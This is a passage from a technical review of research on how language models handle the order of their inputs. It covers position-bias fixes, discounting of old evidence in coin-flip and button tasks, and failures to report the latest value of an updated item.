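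The guarantee has two drawbacks. The model can't compare one option with another while reading them, and it processes several tokens with the same position number, which never happened in training. McIlroy-Young and colleagues compared set-based prompting with all 24 orders of the options on MMLU, the exam in many subjects. It did at least as well as a typical order for Llama 2, but about as badly as the worst order for Llama 3. Results were better with few-shot examples. When the researchers treated four labelled financial statements as a set, accuracy was often higher than when they counted an answer as correct if either of two fixed orders produced it. In a test with ten documents, separating them into a few groups worked better than separating all ten.

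*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents PINE, a method that lets documents attend to one another. Attention within each document still runs from left to right, but each document can also attend to all the others, including later ones. PINE assigns positions separately for each attending document, placing that document last and ordering the others by their relevance to it, with the most relevant nearest. It calculates relevance from attention scores without positional encoding, so the original order of the documents doesn't affect the calculation.

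The researchers tested PINE mainly on judging, in which a model picks the better of two answers. The table gives accuracy (%) in judging answers to reasoning problems. The mean column is the simple average of the two fixed orders.

| Model | Better answer first | Better answer second | Mean | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
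| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues compare PINE with the shuffled order and report gains of 8 to 10 points for most models. However, a random mix of two orders should score close to their mean, and for three of these models the shuffled score is below the scores for both orders. Compared with the mean, PINE scored about 6 points higher for Qwen2.5-72B and 4 points higher for Llama-3-70B, almost the same for Llama-3-8B, and 7 points lower for Qwen1.5-72B. PINE removes the dependence on order, but the evidence that it makes models better judges is weaker than the published gains suggest.

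On questions with retrieved documents, PINE scored 1.2 points above Llama-3-70B's average over answer positions with 10 documents and 2.0 points below it with 20. It took about twice as long as normal for judging and eight times as long with 20 documents, although the researchers had not optimised their code.

A similar trade-off appears in recommendation. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) describes InvariRank, a model that ranks films and books with order-invariant attention. Its rankings hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the candidates, but a model with ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a task) ranked them more accurately.

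### Training on many orders

Training can reduce the effect of order without slowing the model down afterwards. One approach is to copy each training question several times with its documents in different orders, so that the answer appears in every position. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Order Fairness*, found that this can make a model more consistent but less accurate. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on eight orders of each question and measured consistency as the share of answers that agreed across orders. On questions with search results, consistency rose from 81.2% with ordinary fine-tuning to 86.5%, while accuracy fell from 58.8% to 56.3%. On school mathematics problems, consistency rose by 2 points and accuracy fell by 8.

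Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens those that score well. The model answers each question in several orders and gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training signal for each answer is:

α × (question's average − batch average) + (1 − α) × (answer's score − question's average)

The first part rewards questions that the model gets right in most orders, and the second rewards individual correct answers. Suppose a batch has two questions, one answered correctly in all four orders and the other in two of four. The batch average is 0.75. With α = 0.75, each answer to the first question gets a signal of +0.19. For the second question, wrong answers get −0.31 and correct ones get −0.06, because the model was right in only some orders. Consistently wrong answers also get a negative signal, so the model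 can't score well by repeating a mistake. Chu and colleagues report that the method improved both accuracy and consistency on search questions, mathematics and classification.

Another approach is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*, used a model as its own teacher. They observed that when a model fails to retrieve an answer, the error often comes from one or two decisive tokens. In their method, Pos2Distill, the original model answers with the relevant document placed first, where it performs best. A copy of the model then receives the document elsewhere in the input and learns to match the original's probabilities for each token of that answer. An extra term in the training objective protects performance when the document comes first.

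Before training, Mistral-7B's accuracy with the answer document 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th was 72.5%, 62.3%, 60.7%, 63.9% and 64.9%. After training, it was 70.5%, 70.7%, 71.3%, 71.9% and 73.3%. Accuracy fell by 2 points when the answer document came first but rose at the other four positions. The gap between the best and worst positions shrank from 12 points to 3, and average accuracy rose by almost 7 points. The researchers report a gain of that size from only 250 training questions.

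### Training on the worst order

*PEARL* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to handle few-shot examples in the most harmful order. A second, smaller network reads the examples and searches for that order. The language model trains on it, the second network searches for a new weakness, and the two continue in turn. The developers discard the second network after training, so the finished model runs at normal speed.

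They trained Llama-3-8B on 13 tasks and tested it on four others. The score measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. Each cell gives the average score over all orders, then the score if each test item had the order that is worst for it.

| Examples in prompt | Ordinary training | Training on shuffled examples | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.3 / 49.4 | 57.5 / 48.6 | 62.9 / 56.4 |
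| 3 | 57.8 / 38.3 | 56.1 / 39.7 | 63.1 / 46.9 |
| 4 | 59.7 / 30.6 | 57.7 / 31.8 | 63.1 / 39.6 |

Random shuffling helped little, while PEARL raised both the average and the worst case. With four examples, the gap between them was still large, at 23.5 points compared with 29.1 after ordinary training. The worst case falls as examples are added partly because there are more possible orders, 24 for four examples compared with two for two examples. Even if a model's errors were random, its lowest score would be lower over 24 orders than over two.

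### Other tasks and newer models

The gains from PEARL carried over to tasks outside its training data and to much longer prompts. Training used at most five examples and 512 tokens, but worst-case scores were still 24–40% higher than after ordinary training when prompts had 8 to 64 examples and up to 8,000 tokens. Wang, Xiong and colleagues report that the version of Pos2Distill for retrieval also helped with reasoning, and that a version for reasoning helped with retrieval. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) used MMLU questions to train models to read set-based prompts, and accuracy also improved on two other multiple-choice tests. These results are encouraging, but the new tasks resembled the old ones in form, so a model that has learned to ignore the order of answer options may still not have learned to weigh 50 news reports.

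Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and the problem has since shrunk in large systems. GPT-5.2 would gain little from these fixes because its accuracy hardly varied with the position of the answer. Learning to reason may also be an effective fix. *Beyond Isolated Capabilities* (2025) compared Qwen2.5 models with versions trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and found that the reasoning versions depended less on the position of the answer. In one comparison with 80 documents, accuracy rose by 13%, but the reasoning versions give longer answers every time. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* concludes that fixes requiring less computation are still worthwhile where computing power is limited. It also found that balancing option labels across few-shot examples, a common precaution, could worsen position bias in models with fewer than a trillion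 parameters.

Position tests can also miss part of the problem. *Stable-RAG* (2026) kept the answer document in one place and rearranged only the others. Qwen3 models of every size tested gave false answers under some of the orders, and smaller models were generally more affected. A model could therefore do equally well with the answer in any position and still be sensitive to the order of the other documents.

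### Why a stream of events needs its order

All of these methods assume that the order of the items carries no information. This is true of answer options and usually of search results, but not of a record of events. Suppose a log contains "Ana borrowed the laptop" and "Ana returned the laptop". The laptop is back if the entries are in that order, but Ana has it if they are reversed. A model with fully order-invariant attention must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

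The same applies to estimates, such as predicting the next flip of the coin that switched from favouring heads to favouring tails halfway through the series. If each flip is a separate item and order has no effect, a model can use only the totals, so it cannot discover that the next flip will probably be tails. Training a model to give the same answer under every order would also teach it to ignore the switch.

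Putting a date or number inside each item restores the information about order, as McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out for numbered answer options. The model can then work out the sequence from the text if it compares them correctly. This could even be an advantage when records arrive out of order.

PINE has another drawback for streams. A model normally stores its calculations for earlier tokens and reuses them as new text arrives. PINE lets every document attend to every other, so a new event changes the representations of all the old ones, and the model has to process the whole history again.

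A more suitable design would remove order only where it means nothing. For example, an agent might run a search, edit a file and run a second search. The model could treat the results within each search as an unordered set but keep the three steps in sequence. Training could likewise shuffle the results within each search but never move them past the file edit.

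## Coin flips: measuring how fast models discount old evidence

When observations arrive one after another, a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give the old ones. Coin flips are convenient for studying this in language models because the right estimate is easy to calculate, and experimenters can read the model's estimate from the probability it assigns to "heads" as the next word.

### A filter that forgets

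The Bayesian estimate given earlier, (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), can also be written as α/(α + β), where α and β are running counts of heads and tails that both start at 1. Gupta and colleagues add forgetting by shrinking both counts before each new flip:

- after heads, α becomes γα + 1 and β becomes γβ
- after tails, α becomes γα and β becomes γβ + 1

Here γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, every flip counts equally and the result is the ordinary Bayesian estimate. With a smaller γ, a flip k places before the latest one has a weight of γ^k. Over a long series these weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the length of the filter's memory in flips. A γ of 0.9 gives a memory of about ten flips.

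The coin lands tails five times and then heads five times. With γ = 0.88, the first tail changes the counts from 1 each to 0.88 for heads and 1.88 for tails, so the estimate for heads falls from 0.50 to 0.32. The table shows the counts after all ten flips.

| γ | Heads count (α) | Tails count (β) | Estimate for heads | Estimate if the heads had come first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
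| 0.88 | 4.21 | 2.36 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.47 | 1.84 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

At γ = 0.47, the five early flips have almost no effect, and neither does the prior, which fades along with the data.

### The fitted discount factors

Gupta and colleagues used the series described earlier, in which the chance of heads drops from 75% to 25% after 50 of the 100 flips. They recorded each model's probability for heads throughout the series, then searched for the γ that made the filter's predictions closest to the model's. The ordinary Bayesian filter followed roughly the same curve as the models but reacted more slowly to the change. A discounted filter fitted some of the models almost perfectly.

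| Model | Fitted γ | Memory, 1/(1 − γ) | Weight of a flip five places back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 flips | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 flips | 53% |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 flips | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 flips | 16% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 flips | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 flips | 2% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 flips | 0.4% |
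| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 flips | 0.3% |

The researchers conclude that instruction tuning, which turns base models into assistants, generally makes models change their predictions more readily when new evidence arrives. This holds for Llama and Gemma but not for Mistral, whose tuned version bases its predictions on more than three times as many past flips as its base version does. Three pairs of models with mixed results are too few to support a general rule.

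Fitting a single γ to the whole series is also a simplification, since Gupta and colleagues describe the discounting as varying over the course of the prompt. The method needs the model's probabilities, so they could not apply it to closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude.

### Whether this discounting is a mistake

A γ below 1 would be an error if the coin never changed, but this coin did change, and forgetting was useful. With γ = 1, the root mean square difference between the filter's estimate and the coin's true bias over all 100 predictions is about 26 percentage points, because flips from before the change still count fully in the second half of the series. This error falls to about 16 points with γ = 0.88, which is close to the best that any fixed discount can do here. It rises to about 27 points with γ = 0.47, because an estimate based on two or three flips varies too much.

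The base version of Llama and Phi-2 therefore discounted old evidence at almost exactly the best rate for this series. The models with γ below 0.5 discounted it far too fast, even for a coin that switches, and would have done about as well with no discounting.

These fits don't establish that Llama was choosing its discount well, because they can't show whether it would switch to the different discount that a stable coin needs. If a model kept γ at 0.88 for a coin that always lands heads 75% of the time, its estimates would keep varying with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, however many flips it saw. At 0.47, the figure would be 26 points. Counting every flip equally would bring it down to about 4 points after 100 flips. Fitting γ separately on a stable series and a changing one would test whether the model adjusts it, but Gupta and colleagues fitted it only on a changing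 series.

They did give models flips from coins with a fixed bias, but did not fit a discount. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates improved noticeably after as few as three flips and kept improving with more, but even after 100 they did not fully match the coin's bias. A filter with γ below 1 would also fall short of a full match, because it loses old flips as fast as it gains new ones. But the gap could also come from the models' initial lean towards heads, which all of them showed before seeing any flips.

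Telling a model that the coin is stable may not stop it from discounting old flips, since descriptions of a coin influenced the models much less than actual flips did. When a prompt stated the percentage of the time that the coin landed on heads, the base models gave heads a probability of about 60–80%, largely regardless of the stated number. The tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the stated figure was 0% or 100%.

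### Dice, bell curves and a different filter

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, extended the method to two other tasks, again with 100 observations and a sudden change after the fiftieth. One task used a loaded die whose favoured face changed, and the other used numbers scattered around an average that dropped from 2 to −2. They tested the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. The fitted γ was below 1 for every model on both tasks, and it was lower for tuned models than for base models, with no exception reported for Mistral.

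Zhang and colleagues, however, define γ differently from the coin study. They raise the whole belief to the power γ before adding the new observation, whereas the coin study shrinks the counts. For a coin, their rule makes the belief fade towards the uniform prior, so the filter always keeps one imaginary head and one imaginary tail. With γ = 0.47, five tails followed by five heads would give an estimate of 0.73 under their rule and 0.98 under the coin study's. A model that gives 0.73 would get a γ of 0.47 from their filter and a much higher one from the coin study's, so the values from the two papers can't be compared directly.

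Zhang and colleagues also split the error into two parts: the gap between the model and its best-fitting filter, and the gap between that filter and the true probabilities. The first part was typically less than 13% of the total, and they conclude that language models are competent updaters that happen to discount. This result supports the filter as a description of what the models do, but it is weaker evidence that their updating is sound, because a model that matched a filter with a badly chosen γ would also have a small first gap. The second part also includes the errors that any learner makes just after an unannounced change, which reduces the first part's share of the total.

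A discounted filter could also fit a model's behavior even if the model doesn't forget at a steady rate. The model could instead notice the change, drop everything before it, and count all later observations equally. Zhang and colleagues sorted one model's internal states at the 100 steps into two groups by similarity, without using any information about the change, and the groups split almost perfectly at that point. The model may have detected the change, but gradual forgetting would also make late states differ from early ones. Both studies have this ambiguity because every series used for fitting had exactly one change, in the middle.

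### The disagreement about attention

Gupta and colleagues tested whether models discount old evidence because they pay less attention to it, and found no sign that they do. They used series in which a central block of flips came from one coin and the flips on either side came from another. They added up the attention that each group of flips received and compared it with how far the model's estimate was from the Bayesian one. The correlations were close to zero (0.02 and −0.03).

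In the base version of Llama, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.85 between attention to past die rolls and the model's distance from its best-fitting filter. More attention to the past went with better updating on this measure, and they call attention a "primary modulator" of the quality of inference. But the paper's introduction lists among its contributions the finding that quality is "decoupled from the raw magnitude of attention scores", which can't also be true of this result.

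The correlation compares successive steps in a task, so attention and accuracy could both rise as the series gets longer without one affecting the other. Later steps have more past evidence to attend to, and the estimates have settled after their early instability. The two papers also measure accuracy against different filters, one with full memory and one with discounting. Neither paper changed the attention to test its effect on the estimate, as experiments on few-shot labels did by disabling individual attention heads.

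### A coin that stays the same

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested models on a stable coin, which the fits did not include. They told seven open Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters that they were predicting flips of a coin with an unknown bias, then showed them 100 flips. The chance of heads stayed at 25%, 50% or 75% for all 100 flips. To cancel any preference for the letter A or B, they asked each question twice, swapping the answers' letters the second time, and averaged the results.

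The models usually updated their estimates in the right direction, and the larger ones told the three coins apart more clearly. But smaller models tended to stay too close to 50%, and larger ones frequently moved too far towards 0% or 100% when the Bayesian estimate was not close to either.

Forgetting can't be the whole explanation. The prompts gave running totals of heads and tails, so a model given "30 heads, 10 tails" could have calculated the Bayesian estimate of 31/42, or 74%, without remembering individual flips. Forgetting, modeled as a filter with a low γ, would also make estimates for a stable coin erratic but about right on average. The larger models' estimates were too extreme even on average.

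The wording of the question may partly explain the result. The models were told to "Predict the next flip" and reply with one letter. Heads is the best single prediction for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, so an assistant trained to give the best answer could reasonably put nearly all its probability on the letter for heads. Its probability for "A" would then measure its confidence in the answer rather than its estimate of how often the coin lands heads. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions do not directly measure what a model believes.

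This also complicates the fitted discount factors. Lowering γ makes a filter give more weight to recent flips, but it also makes the filter's estimates more extreme. If instruction tuning made a model exaggerate its predictions without changing how much it discounted old flips, the fitted γ might still be lower. A second parameter for exaggeration would help separate the two effects, but neither filter study included one.

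*BayesBench* also tested whether models use what they have inferred. In one task, they read 50 film ratings by an unknown user, with the titles hidden, and had to work out which of four types the user belonged to and predict another rating. The table shows how far their probabilities were from the Bayesian ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

| Model | Type of user | Predicted rating |
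|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models were better at identifying the user but worse at matching the Bayesian forecast. Some gap was inevitable because the Bayesian reasoner had fuller information about each type, but that doesn't explain why the gap was wider for larger models. Models showed a similar tendency towards extremes when they judged medical cases from patients' messages. Depending on the model, they mislabelled between 54% and 95% of the urgent cases, often as emergencies.

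### Forgetful and stubborn players

The coin filter can't represent primacy bias, the opposite of discounting, because its γ never goes above 1. The memory parameter that Guiomar and colleagues fitted to the button game can represent both. It is positive for forgetful players and negative for stubborn ones, and when it is positive, e^(−memory) serves as γ. The same button favours red for the whole game, so any value other than zero is a mistake in this task.

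The pooled value for 46 people was 0.08, equivalent to a γ of 0.92, which means they discounted old evidence slightly. Eight models played at both low and high reasoning effort.

| Model | Memory parameter, low effort | Memory parameter, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | −2.337 | −0.047 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.101 | −0.019 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.089 | −0.013 |
| GPT-5 | −0.037 | −0.005 |
| Grok 3 mini | −0.012 | 0.013 |
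| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.071 | −0.037 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.224 | −0.020 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.255 | −0.056 |

At low reasoning effort, Gemini 2.5 Flash discounted old evidence with a γ of about 0.77, while gpt-oss-20b had the opposite bias, giving the second observation a tenth of the weight of the first and the third a hundredth. At high effort, all eight models had a γ within 0.06 of zero. More reasoning reduced both kinds of bias in every model except Grok 3 mini, which had almost none to begin with. Even a small bias adds up over a long game. With a γ of −0.047, the last of 15 observations has about half the weight of the first.

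In the game where the evidence shifted from favoring button C to favoring button A, gpt-oss-20b had pressed C seven times, seeing five reds and two greens, and A four times, seeing three reds and one green. Green is rare for the target button, so C's second green counted heavily against it. Bayes' rule gives A a 44% chance of being the target and C 29%. At low effort, the model answered C after writing in its reasoning only that it had seen C twice, both times red, which was true of the first two rounds. At high effort, it listed all 15 rounds, counted the reds for each button, checked its count and answered A.

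At high effort, the model chose the button with the highest proportion of reds, 75% against 71%. This method isn't Bayesian, but it happened to give the right answer. A proportion based on a full count doesn't depend on the order of the rounds, which is probably why reasoning at length removes so much of the bias. The old observations are still in the context, so the model only has to include them in the count.

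Better memory explains only part of the improvement from reasoning. Across all the models tested, errors in the final choice depended mainly on how decisively a model acted on the evidence it had accumulated, which alone explained 63% of the variation. This decisiveness also rose with reasoning. The memory parameter is hard to estimate for the weakest players, because it is hard to tell from nearly random choices which observations a player remembers. This makes some of the extreme values less reliable, such as −2.5 for Apertus 8B, which barely used the evidence when choosing.

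Model size didn't reliably predict the memory parameter either, explaining about 12% of its variation across 19 open models. Among models that answered immediately, Qwen3-235B was forgetful (0.65) and Llama-3.1-405B was stubborn (−0.25).

### Order effects in stated probabilities

Observations of coins and buttons need little interpretation. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, from October 2026, instead had models estimate the probability of real biological hypotheses, such as that a drug makes a gene less active in a certain kind of cancer cell. As described earlier, the paper tested the effect of order by moving one strong piece of evidence through a list of ten and keeping everything else the same.

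The researchers measured the effect in decibans, a unit for changes in odds. An increase of ten decibans multiplies the odds by ten, and an increase of one raises a 50% belief to about 56%. The table shows how much more a model believed the hypothesis when the strong item came first than when it came later. A positive figure means primacy. Ibis0 is a family of models the researchers trained from Qwen3-30B-A3B to give accurate probabilities.

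| Model | Effect of coming first (decibans) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier version | +1.01 | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| Qwen3, without thinking | +0.69 | 0.21 to 1.18 |
| Qwen3, with thinking | +0.20 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| Ibis0, without thinking | +0.18 | 0.10 to 0.26 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 |
| Ibis0, with thinking | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 |

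All of these effects are small. The largest would move a belief of 50% by about 6 percentage points, and the slight recency in Claude Opus 5 would move it by less than 2. The test is also fairly gentle, since nine of the ten items in the context are neutral. It doesn't cover cases where early and late evidence conflict, which is where psychological research on people found the strongest recency.

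Thinking lowered the figure by about half a deciban in both Qwen3 and Ibis0. This brought Qwen3 closer to zero but turned Ibis0's small primacy effect into a slightly larger recency effect. In this task, reasoning seems to have shifted weight towards later evidence whether or not this reduced the bias, whereas in the button game it moved models towards zero from both sides. One possible reason is that a model can count coloured lights but has to judge how much a gene experiment matters, and such judgements can't simply be added up. The pattern needs more evidence, since there are only two pairs of models and the interval for Qwen3 barely excludes zero.

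Training for accurate probabilities had mixed effects on how much the order of the evidence mattered. It reduced primacy from 0.69 to 0.18 decibans in the version of Ibis0 that states a probability immediately. The classifier version, which outputs a number directly instead of writing one, had the most accurate forecasts of any model in the study but also the strongest primacy.

For most models, the size of the updates was a bigger problem than their order. The researchers checked how often hypotheses turned out to be true after updates of different sizes. If a model doubled the odds of one hypothesis and left another alone, the first should have become twice as likely as the second, in terms of odds. Every model overreacted. Qwen3's updates without thinking were about eight times too large, measured in decibans. Ibis0's updates without thinking were only slightly too large, and may have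 been about right given the uncertainty. A model could overreact equally to every item and end up just as overconfident in any order, so overreaction isn't the same as recency bias. But the two are hard to tell apart by watching a model's belief swing after each message.

### When the order of measurements changes the model's confidence

*Elicitation Matters* looked at confidence as well as estimates. In its experiment on estimating an unknown function, models made predictions after each measurement without writing out any reasoning. Some runs began with the most informative measurements and others with the least informative.

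The Gaussian process used for comparison becomes steadily more certain as consistent measurements arrive. The language models started out confident, became less confident, and then regained confidence. Their confidence was lowest early on when the most informative measurements came first. When those measurements came last, the models stayed confident for longer while hardly revising their predictions, which checking only the final answer would not reveal.

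The researchers also inserted one measurement that contradicted the rest, either midway or late in the series. Accuracy dropped abruptly in both cases and recovered less after the late one. They attribute the weaker recovery to the smaller number of supporting measurements still to come. But if a model weighed all its measurements equally, the position of the contradiction wouldn't matter, so the result is at least compatible with recency bias. The experiment did not estimate a weight for each position, so it doesn't provide a discount factor to compare with those for coin flips.

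## Overwritten values: returning an old reading instead of the latest

Many models do badly at reporting the latest value of something that has been updated, such as a patient's blood pressure. A model with a general recency bias should do this easily, since ignoring the old readings does no harm. These failures are the strongest evidence that language models don't simply favour whatever came last.

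Psychologists call this failure proactive interference, in which earlier values make the current one harder to recall. The reverse is retroactive interference, in which later values make an earlier one harder to recall.

### Tracking 46 values at once

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of keys and values. A key is a category, and each new value for a key replaces its previous one. In the stream "tools: chisel; landform: delta; tools: hammer; landform: dune", the current values are "hammer" and "dune". The full test had 46 keys with 3 to 400 values each, shuffled so that the same key never appeared twice in a row. At the end, the models had to give the last value of every key.

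Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of values, so each doubling lowered it by a similar number of percentage points. It fell more slowly in larger models. At 400 values per key, the largest models still did fairly well, while accuracy had fallen to zero for all but one model in the next size group.

Most wrong answers were earlier values of the right key. With few updates, the wrong value was usually the one just before the correct one. With more updates, wrong values came from further back in the stream. Under the heaviest load, many were from the start of the stream or had never appeared in it.

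More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a second test with the length fixed. The stream always contained all 46 keys, but the number the model had to report varied. Llama 4 Maverick scored almost 100% when it had to report two keys and less than 5% when it had to report all 46. The text length and the number of old values per key were the same in both cases, so neither alone can explain the failures. Much of the difficulty came from handling many keys at once.

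### First values compared with last values

Chattaraj and Raj used the same kind of stream but asked for either the first or the last value of each key. When each key appeared three times, the 39 models averaged about 94% on both questions. When each key appeared 300 times, they averaged 25% for first values and 3% for last values. People in comparable experiments usually show the opposite pattern, with new information disrupting the old.

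Model size explained 49% of the variation in first-value scores but only 6% of the variation in last-value scores, which was not statistically significant. Wang and Sun had found that larger models did better on last values. The later sample included more models that use only part of their network for each token, so total size is a poor guide to their capacity. The sizes of the closed models are also estimates.

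The models also differ widely, which the averages don't show. The scores below combine accuracy at all six difficulty levels, with a maximum of about 188.

| Model | First value | Last value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 176.9 | 118.6 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128.3 | 57.1 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was almost equally good at returning first and last values, while o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, tied for the best score on first values and had one of the worst on last values. A model that answered everything correctly when each key appeared three times, and nothing correctly when each key appeared ten or more times, would score 22.0. Interference that builds up gradually would not normally cause such a sudden drop in accuracy.

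In single sessions with 200 or more appearances per key, a model's last-value accuracy tended to be either above 85% or below 5%. If the model failed on each of the 46 keys independently, most sessions would score near its average, so something must affect whole sessions at once. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that attention settles on either early or late entries. The model might also apply a wrong procedure to the whole list.

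### Primacy, or trouble picking one item

Chattaraj and Raj interpret the gap between first and last values as a primacy bias, but the last values may also be harder to find. Their paper describes the stream as 46 initial pairs plus the shuffled updates. If the initial pairs come as a block, a model can find every first value in the first 46 entries, where each key appears once. The last values are scattered, so with 46 shuffled keys a reader must go back about 200 entries on average to find them all, and most keys appear several times in that stretch.

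The wrong answers also only partly support primacy. When each key appeared three times, models asked for the last value tended to give an early one. As keys appeared more often, the average position of the wrong value moved towards the middle of the list, where it would be if models picked old values at random.

In a simpler test, the wrong answers tended to be recent values. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, reassigned a single variable several times among unrelated lines and asked for its current value. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect on texts of the same length without reassignments. With reassignments, it made 333 errors, and 331 of these were old values of the right variable. When there were eight old values, 44% of the old-value errors were the most recent old value, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. The model never returned the first value. GPT-4o made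 seven errors after 64 overwrites, and each was one of the two most recent old values.

Recency can also make a model return an old value. In 600 dialogues, Guo and colleagues added a message stating that an old preference was "no longer current". Moving this message from far back in the dialogue to near the question raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of old-value answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no old-value answers in either case.

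These models seem to retain the current value but fail to select it. Guo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal representations. When Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of over 80%. *Lost with a Map* (2026) found that probes read both the old and the new value with 87–94% accuracy at the places where a dialogue mentioned them. At the point where the model had to act, however, the probes were close to chance at telling which value was current.

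### How recency bias and stale answers can coexist

Attention weights sum to one, so many old values can together reduce the attention on a new one, even if each gets little. Suppose a model gives the current entry nine times as much attention as each old entry. The current entry then gets 90% of their combined attention when there is one old entry, 50% when there are nine, and 8% when there are 99. Guo and colleagues use a one-layer model of this kind to explain why errors become more common as updates accumulate. They also show that rotary positional encoding doesn't guarantee that the most recent of several similar entries gets the highest attention score.

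The same reasoning explains how a model can overweight recent coin flips and still fail to report the latest value. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B had a fitted discount factor of 0.88. In a long series, this gives 12% of the total weight to the last flip, 10.6% to the one before it, and about half to the last five or six. These weights strongly bias an estimate of the average towards recent flips, but they are poorly suited to picking out a single item. The last entry outweighs the one before it by so little that a small difference in how well each matches the question could give the earlier one more weight.

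Such a mix-up hardly matters in the coin task, where the model needs only a blend of recent flips, but a question about the current value requires only the latest entry. Llama-3.1-8B is bad at this too, with a last-value score of 57.1. The link between the two results is still an inference, because the coin experiments did not test overwritten values.

There is some direct evidence that attention causes stale answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attention going to old values rather than the current one was 19 percentage points higher when the model answered wrongly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was about 1 point and could be due to chance. Guo and colleagues also disabled attention heads in Pythia-160M, a very small model. Disabling the heads that promoted old values corrected 38% of its old-value errors, compared with 9% for randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

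### Results from newer models

Recent reasoning models have largely solved the simple version of the task. Guo and colleagues overwrote a single value 256 times in each of 36 test dialogues. GPT-4o gave the current value in three or four of the dialogues, depending on the output settings. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave it in 34, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it in all 36.

Wang and Sun concluded in 2025 that reasoning doesn't help, but their models had to report 46 keys, and the reasoning versions ran out of output space at about 100 updates per key or earlier. Reasoning lets a model search the stream one key at a time, but this takes a lot of text when there are many keys.

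Newer models still often fail on much harder logs. In another test, Guo and colleagues described 16 slots holding parcels or software files, then listed 2,048 operations, many of which moved the contents of two to four slots. The model then had to name the item in one slot. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 18 and reached the output limit in another nine. Both got all 40 right when the prompt gave the final contents of every slot.

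This is weak evidence about stale values, because the log doesn't include what is in a slot after a move and the model has to work it out. In one failure, Opus correctly traced an item backwards through 210 moves and then followed the wrong slot. Opus's wrong answers all named items that had been in the slot earlier, but after so many moves nearly every item would have been in nearly every slot.

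Small models still sometimes return an old value instead of the latest, and compressing them can make this worse. Many users run open models with each weight rounded to 4 bits to save memory. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026), in *Compress and Forget*, found that this lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy after 64 updates from 81.0% to 68.3%. Averaged over all their tests, most of them easier, accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 96.5%, so a general benchmark could easily miss the problem. The drop occurred with words, such as the names of colours and occupations, but not with numbers.

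### Reminders, resets and changes to attention

Telling a model to forget the old values improves accuracy only slightly. When Wang and Sun inserted an instruction to forget all previous updates to a key, accuracy with 100 updates rose by less than 10 points. Errors then clustered on the values just before the instruction, as if it had drawn attention to them.

The researchers got better results by inserting a fake conversation partway through the stream, in which the user asked about the current values, the assistant gave an invented answer and the user asked it to track the updates that followed. With this reset, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 updates per key as it normally did with 30 to 45. The model discounts everything before the reset, so the method would be harmful if a key's last update came before the reset or if the user later asked about the history.

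Guo and colleagues tried redirecting attention with a program that identified the current and old values in a dialogue. In selected attention heads, it then raised the scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones. They compared this with a reminder that stated the current value just before the question. The table shows accuracy (%).

| Model | No fix | Attention redirected | Reminder |
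|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5 | 95.2 | 99.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5 | 41.7 | 98.5 |
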